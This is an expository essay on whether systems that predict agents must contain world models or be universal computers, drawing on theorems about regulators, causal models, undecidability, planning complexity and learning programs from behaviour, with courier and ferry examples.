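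In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues reported an attempt to simulate 1,052 individual Americans using two-hour interviews. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer as that person in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The model matched 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model did about 85% as well as the people themselves. Models given only demographic details reached about 71% on this relative scale. The interviews therefore added information about individuals, though they may have covered some of the same topics as the survey.

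The simulated people did less well in economic games, where the corresponding score, based on correlations, was 0.66. They did better as a group. Park and colleagues also ran five experiments on the real and the simulated participants, and the same four published effects appeared in both groups.

A larger test of such "digital twins" was less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies comparing people with twins built from detailed information each person had given earlier. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of models given only a person's demographics. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, though the detailed information did raise it, so the twins captured some of the differences between people. They did better on personality and social life than on politics, and better for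 people with more education and higher incomes.

High accuracy and low correlation can go together because many questions have a popular answer. Suppose 700 of 1,000 couriers would accept a new rota. A model that predicts "yes" for all of them is right 70% of the time, but it doesn't distinguish between individuals and overestimates the total by 300. A model that predicts "yes" for 700 couriers picked at random gets the total exactly right, but its predictions are correct for only about 58% of individuals (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A company could use the second model to estimate how many couriers would accept, but neither model would help it identify which ones.

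## Must a modeller of capable agents have a world model of its own?

A company can predict whether its couriers will accept a new rota without knowing much about roads. But the route a very good courier would take to get a parcel across a flooded town depends on what she knows about bridges, detours and ferries. It seems that a predictor of her route would need a world model too, meaning an internal model of how the surroundings respond to actions. Several theorems set out what a capable agent must know about its surroundings, but extending them to predictors of agents takes a separate argument.

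### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results concerns regulators, which are devices or people that keep some outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must share a structure with (be isomorphic with) the system it regulates.

Suppose a van leaves three, four or five parcels at depot A each morning, and a clerk adds two, one or none so that the shelf always holds five. If he also tossed a coin to decide which of two storerooms to fetch them from, the shelf would still hold five, but his behaviour would be needlessly complicated. The theorem shows that the simplest successful regulator takes one fixed action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby count the resulting rule (add two when three arrive, one when four arrive and none when five arrive)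 as a model of the deliveries.

This is much less than most people mean by a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule can even be a constant. For example, a second clerk might throw out every parcel each morning, whatever the van brings, so the shelf is always empty. His rule would also count as a model under the theorem. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that the 1970 paper's title and summary may be the most misleading its author has seen on any mathematics paper.

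Virgo and colleagues add that the original theorem leaves out good regulators that are needlessly complicated. Their own theorem, about the beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator, covers all good regulators. They start with a "good set" of acceptable combinations of the agent's state and the environment's state. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a group that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. An observer can then read each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the conditions paired with it. If a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, "heater on" might be read as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22. The clerk who throws everything out needs only one internal state, so his belief is always that the van may have brought any number of parcels.

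Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the original theorem and a related result in control theory define "internal model" so loosely that the definition fits systems that don't use one. Thobani concludes that the two results provide no evidence that an agent needs an internal model.

We have to assume more about the agent to get a stronger conclusion. A regulator can keep one quantity steady in fixed conditions with very little information, but this is much harder if the conditions or goals keep changing.

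### Adapting to many changes takes a causal model

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent makes good decisions after many different changes to its environment, those decisions determine an approximate causal model of that environment.

For example, the courier's log didn't show whether she would be at depot A with probability 0.8 or 0.5 if the clerk lit the lamp there by hand. Suppose a forecaster has to bet each morning on whether she is at A or B. The clerk announces that he will light the lamp with probability $q$, and will otherwise phone the courier and send her to B. If the lamp draws her, she is at A with probability $0.8q$, so the forecaster should switch his bet from B to A once $q$ exceeds 0.625. If the lamp has no effect, the probability is $0.5q$, which is never more than one half, so he has no reason to switch. Anyone who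 sees his bets can work out which mechanism he has in effect assumed, and if he bets optimally, it is the true one.

The general proof works by finding mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes, then calculating the causal links and their probabilities from them. It covers every variable that influences the outcome the agent cares about. For almost all decision tasks, optimal decisions determine the causal model exactly. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much an outcome varies but never its average. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall (the agent's "regret"), and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such interventions.

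These conditions are demanding: the agent must do well after every change in a very large family, and it has a separate policy for each change, as if it had been told what changed. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes a courier driving around town but includes a forecaster's bets and prediction tasks in general.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

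Richens, Abel and colleagues dropped this last restriction. Their agents act in an environment with a finite number of states, where every state is reachable from every other and the effects of actions don't change over time. The agent always sees the current state, and its policy maps the goal it is given and the history so far to an action.

The simplest goals are to bring about some state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals or offer alternatives, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare its chances of completing the repair with its chances of finding the engineer.

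The proof uses either-or goals to extract the probabilities behind the agent's choices. Suppose a courier can reach an island only by a ferry, which takes her across on 70% of her attempts. We don't know this number, but we can give her a goal: either turn left now and then get across at most six times in her next ten attempts, or turn right now and then get across more than six times. The turn doesn't affect the ferry and only commits her to one of the two outcomes. We then repeat this with other numbers in place of six.

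| Number in the goal | Chance of at most that many crossings | Chance of more | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

Her choice switches at seven, so we can estimate that the ferry takes her across about seven times in ten. We learned this only from her first turns, without watching the ferry.

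The courier doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues assume that an agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, and call $\delta$ its failure rate. With $\delta = 0.1$, she still has to make the best turn in all four rows. With $\delta = 0.5$, she could make the wrong turn at six or seven, so she could switch at six, seven or eight, and our estimate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

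For a true probability $P$, an estimate $\hat{P}$ and a maximum goal depth $n$, they prove that

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 reveals a lot if it can pursue long enough goals, since the error at depth 1,001 is again at most about 0.07. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For an event with probability 0.01, the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 can be as large as about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent's choices might not show that the event can happen at all.

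This method uses an agent's policy and goal to find a model of the world, whereas inverse planning uses the policy and a model of the world to find the goal. Richens and colleagues note that the method recovers less causal knowledge than an agent needs to adapt to changed environments. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one influences the other.

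We can't estimate transition probabilities from an agent's choices if it must achieve its goals immediately after its first action. Suppose the courier wants to be on the island at the next step and can choose between two ferries. If she takes the first, we learn that it is at least as reliable as the second, but both might run almost always or almost never. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no limits on the transition probabilities, so only goals that take several steps require a world model.

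A further experiment tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. The environment had 20 states and five actions, and the agents learned from records of random behaviour. At every depth tested, each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about the accuracy of the recovered model. But the model's average error was low, and as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, it shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its assumptions. This result is encouraging for real agents, which are rarely good at everything, though the environment was tiny.

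### Hidden states, random choices and uneven skill

Several papers have since relaxed these assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that always chose its first turn by tossing a coin would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would reveal nothing about whether it had a world model.

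Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough. We could offer the courier a choice between getting across on each of her next three attempts and missing the boat on her next attempt. If the ferry takes her 70% of the time, the chances are 0.34 and 0.30, so she should choose the three crossings. If we ask for four crossings instead, the chance of making all four is 0.24, so she should choose the miss. From these two answers, we can calculate that the ferry takes her across between 68% and 72% of the time.

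The theorem still holds when the agent can't see the full state of its environment. The goals concern the real states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Even an agent that sees the same thing everywhere would have to know the transition probabilities to make the right first choice. If the goals concerned only what the agent sees, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. The goals in the proof have no deadlines, so moving at random after the first choice is an optimal plan. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

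In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what an agent has to remember when it sees only part of the situation. For example, a clerk can leave the shelf at A empty and has to bet on whether the courier will then go to B. On nine days in ten, the courier follows her rule of switching after two empty visits, and on the tenth she does the opposite. The chance that she goes to B is 0.9 if she has already had one empty visit and 0.1 if she has had none. A clerk who remembers which is the case can win 90% of his bets. If his memory is the same in both cases, he has to bet the same way in both and wins only half on average over the two.

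Nayebi proves that any agent that does well on average at such bets must distinguish between pasts that call for different confident bets. So it has to keep some of the distinctions an ideal predictor makes, but only those its tasks depend on. The clerk can win the bets without knowing the probabilities, as long as he knows whether each is above or below one half. To recover the probabilities, we would have to offer him a choice between his bet and lotteries with various known chances, and see where he switches. Even then, we could learn the effects of interventions from his choices, but not counterfactuals, which are the highest of Pearl's three levels.

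Real agents are also better at some things than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an agent that isn't optimal, and whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal, can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit at every depth. Small weaknesses multiply, so if an agent's chance of achieving each step is 90% of the best possible, its chance of achieving seven in a row is only 48% of the best possible. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. With $P = 0.5$ and a failure rate of 0.1, this gives maximum errors of about 0.08 at depth 11 and 0.04 at depth 101. These limits are tighter than those of Richens and colleagues, but the certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check what an agent knows about an environment that is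 already familiar to us.

A policy for a single goal also carries information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy contains $n \log m$ bits of it, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For a town with ten junctions and four roads at each, that is 20 bits, which is enough to specify the best road at every junction but not how likely each road is to be open. Researchers can learn more if they can also read an agent's estimates of how well each action serves each goal. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which these estimates fit only one world model.

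Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) extend this result to a setting close to that of language models. Their paper, *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proves that agents that can carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have *partial* world models, which cover only the states and actions that matter for those intentions. In experiments with tabletop robots, agents planning with partial models searched fewer options and earned higher rewards than those planning with full models.

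### From the agent to its predictor

None of these theorems mentions a predictor that has learned by watching a capable agent. The argument that follows is an inference from them.

Suppose a predictor has learned from records of a skilled courier. Given a goal and the history so far, it assigns a probability to each action she might take next. Together with a program that always takes the most probable action, the predictor forms a policy. If this policy achieves deep goals in the real town with a limited failure rate, it satisfies the definition used by Richens and colleagues, whose theorem holds however the agent was trained. We can then ask the predictor the same either-or questions we asked the courier, and work out from its answers how likely the ferry is to take her across.

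This argument fails if the predictor is accurate only on the behaviour in its records. The courier may always have had the goal of delivering a parcel to the island, and always gone to the quay and waited. She would have done this whether the ferry took her 70% or 30% of the time, because there was no other way across. A predictor can therefore forecast all these choices without any information about the ferry. High accuracy on the records doesn't show that the imitation would be capable either. The driverless van in the previous section went wrong even with a perfect predictor of the courier, and small errors accumulate over many steps. A predictor that picks the courier's action 99% of the time at each step, with independent errors, matches her on all of 100 steps only 37% of the time.

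Some forecasts about capable agents need very little knowledge of the world. A person who can't predict a single move in a chess game can still be sure that a grandmaster will beat a beginner. A predictor might learn that a courier nearly always delivers on time and forecast that she will do so in a town it knows nothing about. But it would need to know the town to forecast her route.

The model we recover from an imitation may also be wrong about the world. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are consistent with its own beliefs about the environment, the same questions reveal those beliefs, even if they are false. If the courier wrongly believes that the ferry takes her only 30% of the time, a faithful imitation will switch at three crossings in ten. So a predictor of this courier might contain her mistaken model of the town but no accurate one.

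An accurate model of the town is more useful for predicting many couriers than for predicting one. Suppose a predictor has to imitate 1,000 couriers in a town with 2,000 transition probabilities, and each courier is wrong about ten of them. Storing a separate model for each courier would take two million numbers, but storing one accurate model and each courier's mistakes would take only 12,000. This doesn't prove that training would find the more compact solution, but the saving is of the same kind that makes representing goals and beliefs useful to a predictor.

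Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to predictors more directly, because it covers prediction tasks. If a predictor keeps making good forecasts of where the courier will go after people change the lamp, the parcels and what she has been told, its forecasts determine an approximate causal model of what influences her. But this holds only if the predictor meets the theorem's demanding conditions, and testing it on more days like those in the log wouldn't show whether it does.

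### Two objections

The first objection is that a policy can determine a fact without the agent representing or using it. Richens and colleagues accept this. They claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their experimental environment has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. A table with 200,000 entries could store the right answers to 100 either-or questions about each combination. Together the entries would determine every transition probability, but no entry would contain one, and nothing would calculate with these probabilities. The table would be like the program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking them up.

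A table becomes much less plausible as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that can handle all kinds of goals can't have memorised the answers and must compute them. A world model with a planner is a compact way to do so, though the theorems don't show that it is the only way. Researchers would have to look inside a predictor to find out whether it works like this. They could search its activations for a representation of the ferry's reliability, increase the represented value, and check whether the predicted first turn now switches at a higher number of crossings.

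The method can also miss an accurate world model if the agent plans badly, because its choices may then reveal little about the model. The taxi network trained on random walks had an internal map of Manhattan but still made illegal turns.

The second objection is that a predictor trained on the next item resembles an agent that seeks only immediate outcomes, and such agents don't need a world model. This confuses how far ahead the predictor is trained to predict with how far ahead the courier plans. Her first turn is a single action, but the right choice depends on ten future attempts to catch the ferry. A predictor that gets this action right for every version of the question has to make the same comparison she does, even though its training scores only the next item.

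A predictor also differs from an agent with immediate goals because it outputs probabilities, whereas the agent's choice of ferry shows only which one is more reliable. A predictor trained on a log of each attempt and whether the courier got across will output something close to 0.7 for the next crossing, which is the transition probability. It learns this from the ferry's behaviour, so it would learn it even if the courier were incompetent.

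The objection is right that training may push a predictor only weakly towards a world model. If few records show the courier choosing between plans whose success depends on the ferry's exact reliability, failing to represent that reliability adds little to the training loss, as with rare long runs of parcels. A predictor could therefore do well on nearly all of her records and still fail the either-or questions.

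## Does modelling an agent require universal computation?

A predictor has to store the number 0.7 and calculate with it to answer the either-or questions about the ferry. An agent can do much longer calculations before it acts, and a predictor that can't match them will sometimes forecast the wrong action. This suggests to some people that a modeller of agents has to be a universal computer, a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory.

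### The argument that it does

The standard definition of a program comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a machine with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads one square, writes a symbol there, moves along the tape or stays put, and updates its internal state. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person or device could follow mechanically.

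The courier can also simulate a Turing machine. Suppose depot A has a long row of lockers, and she starts at the right-hand end with a piece of chalk. If a locker has a mark, she wipes it off and moves one locker to the left. If it has no mark, she makes one and stops. If marks are 1s and blanks are 0s, she has added one to a binary number. With a longer list of rules and enough lockers, she could carry out any procedure. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a formal version of this. Its agent has no memory between steps, but it can write notes to an external graph. It can simulate any Turing machine by reading the current note and its two neighbours, and adding a note whenever it reaches the end of the chain of notes.

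From here, the argument for universality takes three steps.

1. An agent can follow any procedure, and its next action can depend on the result. For example, the courier might go to B if the last locker ends up marked and to A if it doesn't.
2. There are infinitely many procedures, so a modeller that has to handle any agent can't have a built-in part for each. It has to take a description of the agent as data and run it.
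3. A machine that can do this for every program is universal by definition.

The third step requires less machinery than one might expect. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a universal Turing machine treats the contents of one of its tapes as a program and simulates the machine that program describes. The universal machine's own rules never change. Very simple systems can be universal, including the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on.

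The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach came close to this argument in Clearer Thinking's interview *Is the universe a computer?* (2022). He said that a system can recognise patterns such as the look of a bird from correlations between pixels, whereas agents are state machines that are "typically Turing complete, in some sense". He then asked at what level a modelling system becomes able to design Turing machines as models of its environment. He agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that predicting an agent means building one algorithm to predict another. But he didn't explain what he meant by "in some sense", and he didn't claim that every modeller of an agent must be universal.

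In Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that open-ended evolution requires organisms that can construct copies of themselves, and that such a constructor must contain a full Turing machine. By this argument, even a bacterium contains a universal machine, though one with limited resources. That doesn't mean an observer needs a universal machine to model the bacterium. In the same chapter, he describes how bacteria find food by tumbling more often when its concentration is falling and less often when it is rising. An observer could forecast much of a bacterium's swimming from that rule alone.

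*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) argues that any agent able to reach arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete. However, its proof lets the agent use the environment as its tape, so the universal system is the agent and its environment together, and the agent may not be universal on its own.

### The argument that it doesn't

A real courier has limited memory, a limited number of lockers and a limited working day. If everything that can affect her choices fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ different situations, and a state machine with that many states can reproduce her behaviour exactly. Strict universality requires unlimited memory, so no physical agent or modeller has it. When people call a laptop universal, they mean that it would be universal with unlimited memory.

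Forecasts are also finite. Suppose a predictor must cover the courier's next thirty days, and each day she observes one of two things. A table could list what she would do after each of the $2^{30}$ possible series of observations, about a billion in all.

Modelling a particular agent often takes far less than that, as the courier's four states show. A handful of states is also enough to predict the behaviour of the digger wasp *Sphex* in a story Agüera y Arcas retells in Antikythera's *Other Minds*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, leaves it outside her burrow while she inspects the nest, and then pulls it in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, she put it back and went in to check again. He got her to repeat this dozens of times.

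The wasp may not be a fair example, because the definition in *Discovering Agents* requires an agent to change its policy when the effects of its actions change, and the wasp didn't. But a more adaptable agent is still finite.

The problem with this argument is that a finite machine can be impractically large. Suppose the courier gets a list of stops each morning, chosen from 40 streets, and always goes to the nearest stop she hasn't visited yet. There are $2^{40}$ possible lists, so a table of her routes would need about a trillion rows. A program that computes her route needs only a few lines of instructions and the 820 distances between pairs of places (the 40 streets and the depot). A modeller of many such couriers would benefit from storing and running a short program for each. It would then contain something like an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, but it would only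 have to run programs of limited length for a limited time.

### Which agents, and how exactly?

Whether a modeller needs to be universal therefore depends on what we ask of it.

| What the modeller has to forecast | What is enough |
|---|---|
| One known agent with limited memory | A state machine for that agent, which may be small |
| Any agent whose program it is given, up to a fixed length and a fixed number of steps | An interpreter with limited memory and time |
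| Any agent whose program it is given, with no limit on length or steps | A universal machine |

A text predictor's task is closest to the one in the middle row. Anyone can invent a procedure, type it into a prompt and ask where a courier who follows it will go. Nobody can prepare a predictor for every such procedure, but prompts have a maximum length and users will wait only a limited time for an answer.

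Modelling an agent can take even less computation if the forecasts only need to be approximate. Suppose that on one day in a thousand the courier does a very long calculation and goes to A if the answer is even. A predictor that can't do the calculation can still give each depot a probability of one half. On those days its training loss is 0.69 higher than that of a predictor that knows the answer, but averaged over all days the difference is only 0.0007, so training would hardly push a network to learn the calculation.

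This saving depends on letting the predictor do badly on some days. If we require every forecast to be within 0.1 of the true probability, approximation doesn't help with deterministic agents. The true probability of each of their actions is 0 or 1, so rounding a forecast that close gives the exact answer.

People usually accept the first kind of approximation. In Antikythera's *Many Worlds*, Agüera y Arcas argues that theory of mind predicts people where physics fails, and lets a couple, Céline and Jesse, predict each other's behaviour six months ahead. Neither has to simulate six months of the other's brain activity to do that, but such a forecast covers very little of what the other person will do in the meantime.

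### What a universal machine still couldn't answer

Even a universal machine can't answer every question about an agent whose program it has. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually finish.

The proof is by contradiction. If such a checker existed, we could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program as its input. D runs the checker to test whether that program would finish if given its own text. If the result is "yes", D goes into an endless loop, and if it is "no", D stops. When we give D its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker's result is that D finishes, and finishes if the result is that D runs forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no correct checker exists.

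Suppose the courier works through some procedure on the lockers at A and goes to B only when she has finished. A general method for working out whether she will *ever* go to B would solve the halting problem, because her procedure could be any program. A universal machine can simulate her day by day, and if she goes to B, the simulation will eventually show it. If she never goes, the simulation will run forever without settling the question, because at every point she might still finish the next day.

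Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to every question about what a program computes, except those that have the same answer for all programs. No general method can tell whether a courier's instructions would give the wrong address for at least one parcel. But we can check whether the instructions are longer than 100 lines, because that depends only on their text. We can also check whether the courier will reach B within thirty days by simulating thirty days.

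Some writers use these results to argue that agents are inherently unpredictable. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) reduces the halting problem to predicting an agent's choice between two options, and concludes that no algorithm can predict this choice for every agent. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* claims that for every agent it counts as autonomous, there is some condition such that no algorithm can determine, from every starting point, whether the agent and its environment will ever meet it.

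Neither result is much of an obstacle to ordinary forecasting. The first applies only to agents that might deliberate forever, because if the courier is certain to choose eventually, simulating her will reveal her choice. Both results also require unlimited memory. In a finite town with no randomness, the whole arrangement of courier, lockers and parcels must eventually repeat. Events then recur in the same order, so anything that hasn't happened by the first repeat never will.

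That method works in principle, but it can be hopelessly slow. If the arrangement takes 100 bits to describe, there are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ possibilities, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second could need 40 trillion years. However, the theorems rule out only a method that works for every agent. We can predict that the courier with four states will leave A for B without simulating her, because she finds nothing on a quarter of her visits and so is certain to have two empty visits at A eventually.

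### How hard it is to predict a planner

In practice, a system that models planners will run out of time long before it reaches an undecidable question. Complexity theory sorts problems into classes by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Problem | Class | What this means |
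|---|---|---|
| Find the best plan when every state is listed and visible | P-complete | The time grows only as a power of the size, but working in parallel probably can't speed it up much |
| Decide whether any plan reaches a goal when states are combinations of facts | PSPACE-complete | A modest amount of memory is enough, but all known methods can take exponential time |
| Find the best plan for a limited number of steps when the state is partly hidden | PSPACE-complete | As above |
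| Decide whether any plan is likely enough to succeed when the state is partly hidden and there is no time limit | Undecidable | No method works in every case |

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved the first and third results in 1987. If a town has 1,000 junctions and the courier has a list of how likely each road is to be open, she can compute her best route fairly quickly. Tom Bylander proved the second in 1994. If the town has 30 gates that can each be open or locked, a short description covers $2^{30}$ arrangements of gates, and the shortest plan may be enormously long, as in the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle with short rules.

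Hidden facts make planning harder because the courier has to plan from her beliefs. There can be infinitely many possible beliefs, as there were for the observer who saw only which depot she visited. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that planning with hidden facts is undecidable when there is no time limit.

Reasoning about other people's beliefs can itself require a lot of computation. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses studied how hard it is to decide whether a set of statements about beliefs is consistent. For one person's beliefs, the problem is NP-complete, so a correct solution is quick to check but no known method always finds one quickly. With two or more people, the statements can be nested, as in "the clerk thinks the courier thinks he moved the parcel", and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. If the statements can also refer to common knowledge, which is what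 everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, and every method takes exponential time in the worst case. Halpern later showed that the problem is again NP-complete if nesting stops at a fixed depth and there is no common knowledge. People rarely reason through more than a few levels, so a predictor of people may never need to solve the harder versions.

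These results all describe the hardest cases for an ideal reasoner. A courier who has five minutes to choose a route uses rules of thumb instead of solving a PSPACE-complete problem, and a predictor has to match those rules, including the mistakes they lead to. A perfect planner would be much harder to predict, because predicting its choices is as hard as finding the best plan.

The extended Church–Turing thesis also gives a general reason to expect that simulating a real agent won't take vastly more computation than the agent's own thinking. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, describe it as the claim that if a physical device takes $t$ steps to compute something, a Turing machine can do the same in at most $t^c$ steps, where $c$ is a constant for that device. They note that it is less widely accepted than the original Church–Turing thesis. Even if it is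 true, it helps only a modeller that already knows the agent's program.

### Forecasting without simulating

A modeller can sometimes predict an agent without simulating each of its steps. If the courier keeps driving round the same seven stops, she will be one stop past her starting point after a million stops, because a million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one. *Survival* gives a similar example from the Game of Life, the "glider", which is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Anyone who recognises a glider on an otherwise empty grid can predict the grid's whole future without updating any cells.

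*Free agency and determinism* (2021) conjectures that shortcuts like these are exceptions. A universal machine can reproduce the output of any other machine, but for most machines, according to the conjecture, it can do so only through some form of step-by-step simulation. The better-known idea of computational irreducibility concerns whether a predictor can get the result faster than the original process. Under the conjecture, even a slow predictor would have to contain an image of the original's steps.

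Nobody has proved this, and it may have little bearing on agents even if it is true. "Most machines" means most of all possible programs, and people are far from a random sample of those. Much of what a courier does, for example, is habit, which makes shortcuts possible.

Chess is a good place to look for shortcuts because strong chess programs such as Stockfish choose moves by searching huge numbers of possible continuations. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves, using positions from 10 million games. To play, a program chose the move with the highest predicted value, without searching ahead. Against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level.

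So a predictor can forecast the results of a search well enough to play chess very well without running the search. But this predictor was still weaker than Stockfish, and its training depended on search, because Stockfish had searched in advance to produce about 15 billion training examples.

A network that plays without a search program may also look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues examined this in the network behind Leela Chess Zero, another leading chess program. They chose positions in which the best move depends on what happens later, and patched the activations for one square at a time. Patching the destination square of the best move two turns ahead had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. A probe could also predict that later move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

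Leela's network therefore does some of what a simulation does, at least in positions selected to require look-ahead. Its fixed number of layers limits how far it can look ahead in a single pass. The experiment also shows that strong play "without search" is poor evidence that a network isn't simulating, so researchers have to examine its internal computations to find out.

### Learning an agent's program from its behaviour

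A modeller that can run any program still has to find the right one. In 1967, Mark Gold asked when a learner can do this from examples. His learner sees examples one at a time and proposes a program after each. It succeeds "in the limit" if it settles on a correct program after finitely many mistakes, though it may never be able to detect that it has settled.

Gold proved that no single learner can settle on a correct program for every computable function from inputs and outputs alone, even if it eventually sees every possible input. Going through all programs in order and keeping the first that fits the examples doesn't work, because some programs never produce an answer for some inputs. By the halting problem, the learner can't always tell these from programs that are merely slow.

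Papazov and Flammarion show that information about computation time removes this obstacle. If the learner knows that the function belongs to a class with a time limit, such as the functions computable in polynomial time, it can learn the function in the limit from inputs and outputs. It can also learn *any* computable function if each example comes with a rough upper bound on how long the calculation took. The bound lets the learner reject a program that takes too long, then retry it later with more time in case the first limit was too strict. It would help someone modelling the courier to know that she never spends more than an hour on a decision.

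Seeing the agent's intermediate steps helps in a different way. Suppose the log records which locker the courier looks at, what she writes on it and which way she moves next. Only her finite table of rules is still hidden. Papazov and Flammarion prove that the learner's problem then reduces to inferring a finite-state transducer, whose inputs are the marks she reads and whose outputs are her marks and movements. They compare this to a student who watches a teacher work at a blackboard without seeing inside the teacher's brain. Similarly, language models tend to reason more accurately and handle longer problems better when their training text includes intermediate steps.

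This doesn't make learning easy. The learner has to know in advance what kind of machine it is watching. Papazov and Flammarion prove that, even with the working visible, the number and length of the examples needed to identify a program can't be bounded by any polynomial in the program's size. One of the courier's rules might apply only after a very long and unusual series of marks, and a log without that series contains no evidence of the rule.

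An ideal learner would keep every program consistent with its observations and give more weight to shorter ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* attributes this approach to Ray Solomonoff and Marcus Hutter. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program counts for eight times as much as a 13-bit one. No computer can do this exactly, again because of the halting problem.

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine with limits on memory and time, and trained transformers and other networks to predict the output. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. This is evidence that a predictor can learn a fairly general skill of guessing the process behind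 a sequence, which it would need to model an unfamiliar agent. The networks were given only short outputs from short computations, so the results don't show that they became universal.

### The objection that living agents aren't algorithms

So far we have assumed that some program describes the agent. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living agents differ from algorithms in three fundamental ways. First, organisms build and maintain themselves, so they have goals of their own, whereas an algorithm's goals come from outside. Second, an organism's "software" is inseparable from its body, while computers are designed to keep software and hardware separate. Third, organisms live in a "large world" full of ill-defined problems, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" where everything is already defined.

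Jaeger accepts that algorithms can simulate or mimic agency, and denies only that the result is real agency. For the first two differences, simulation is enough to model an agent. A model of the courier doesn't have to get hungry to predict when she will stop for lunch. Likewise, a language model doesn't need purposes of its own, which Barandiaran and Almendros argue it lacks, to predict what an agent will do.

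The large world is a more serious problem. If a model's only possible outputs are "A" and "B", it can't predict that the courier will build a bridge out of empty crates to cross a flooded road. Jaeger holds that algorithms can't create new ways of representing a situation, because their world contains only what their instructions and data define. But a text predictor doesn't need a separate output for every kind of action. It can assign a probability to any sentence, including a new one about a bridge made of crates. Researchers can test whether that probability is sensible.

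Other writers reject Jaeger's starting point. Jaeger uses self-construction to separate organisms from algorithms, but Agüera y Arcas treats it as a form of computation. Papazov and Flammarion take it as the prevailing view that a Turing machine can simulate the human brain's processes. In a debate about consciousness on The Jim Rutt Show's *Joscha Bach on Synthetic Intelligence*, Bach similarly argued that an ordinary computer could emulate brain-like hardware step by step and give the same answers, only more slowly.

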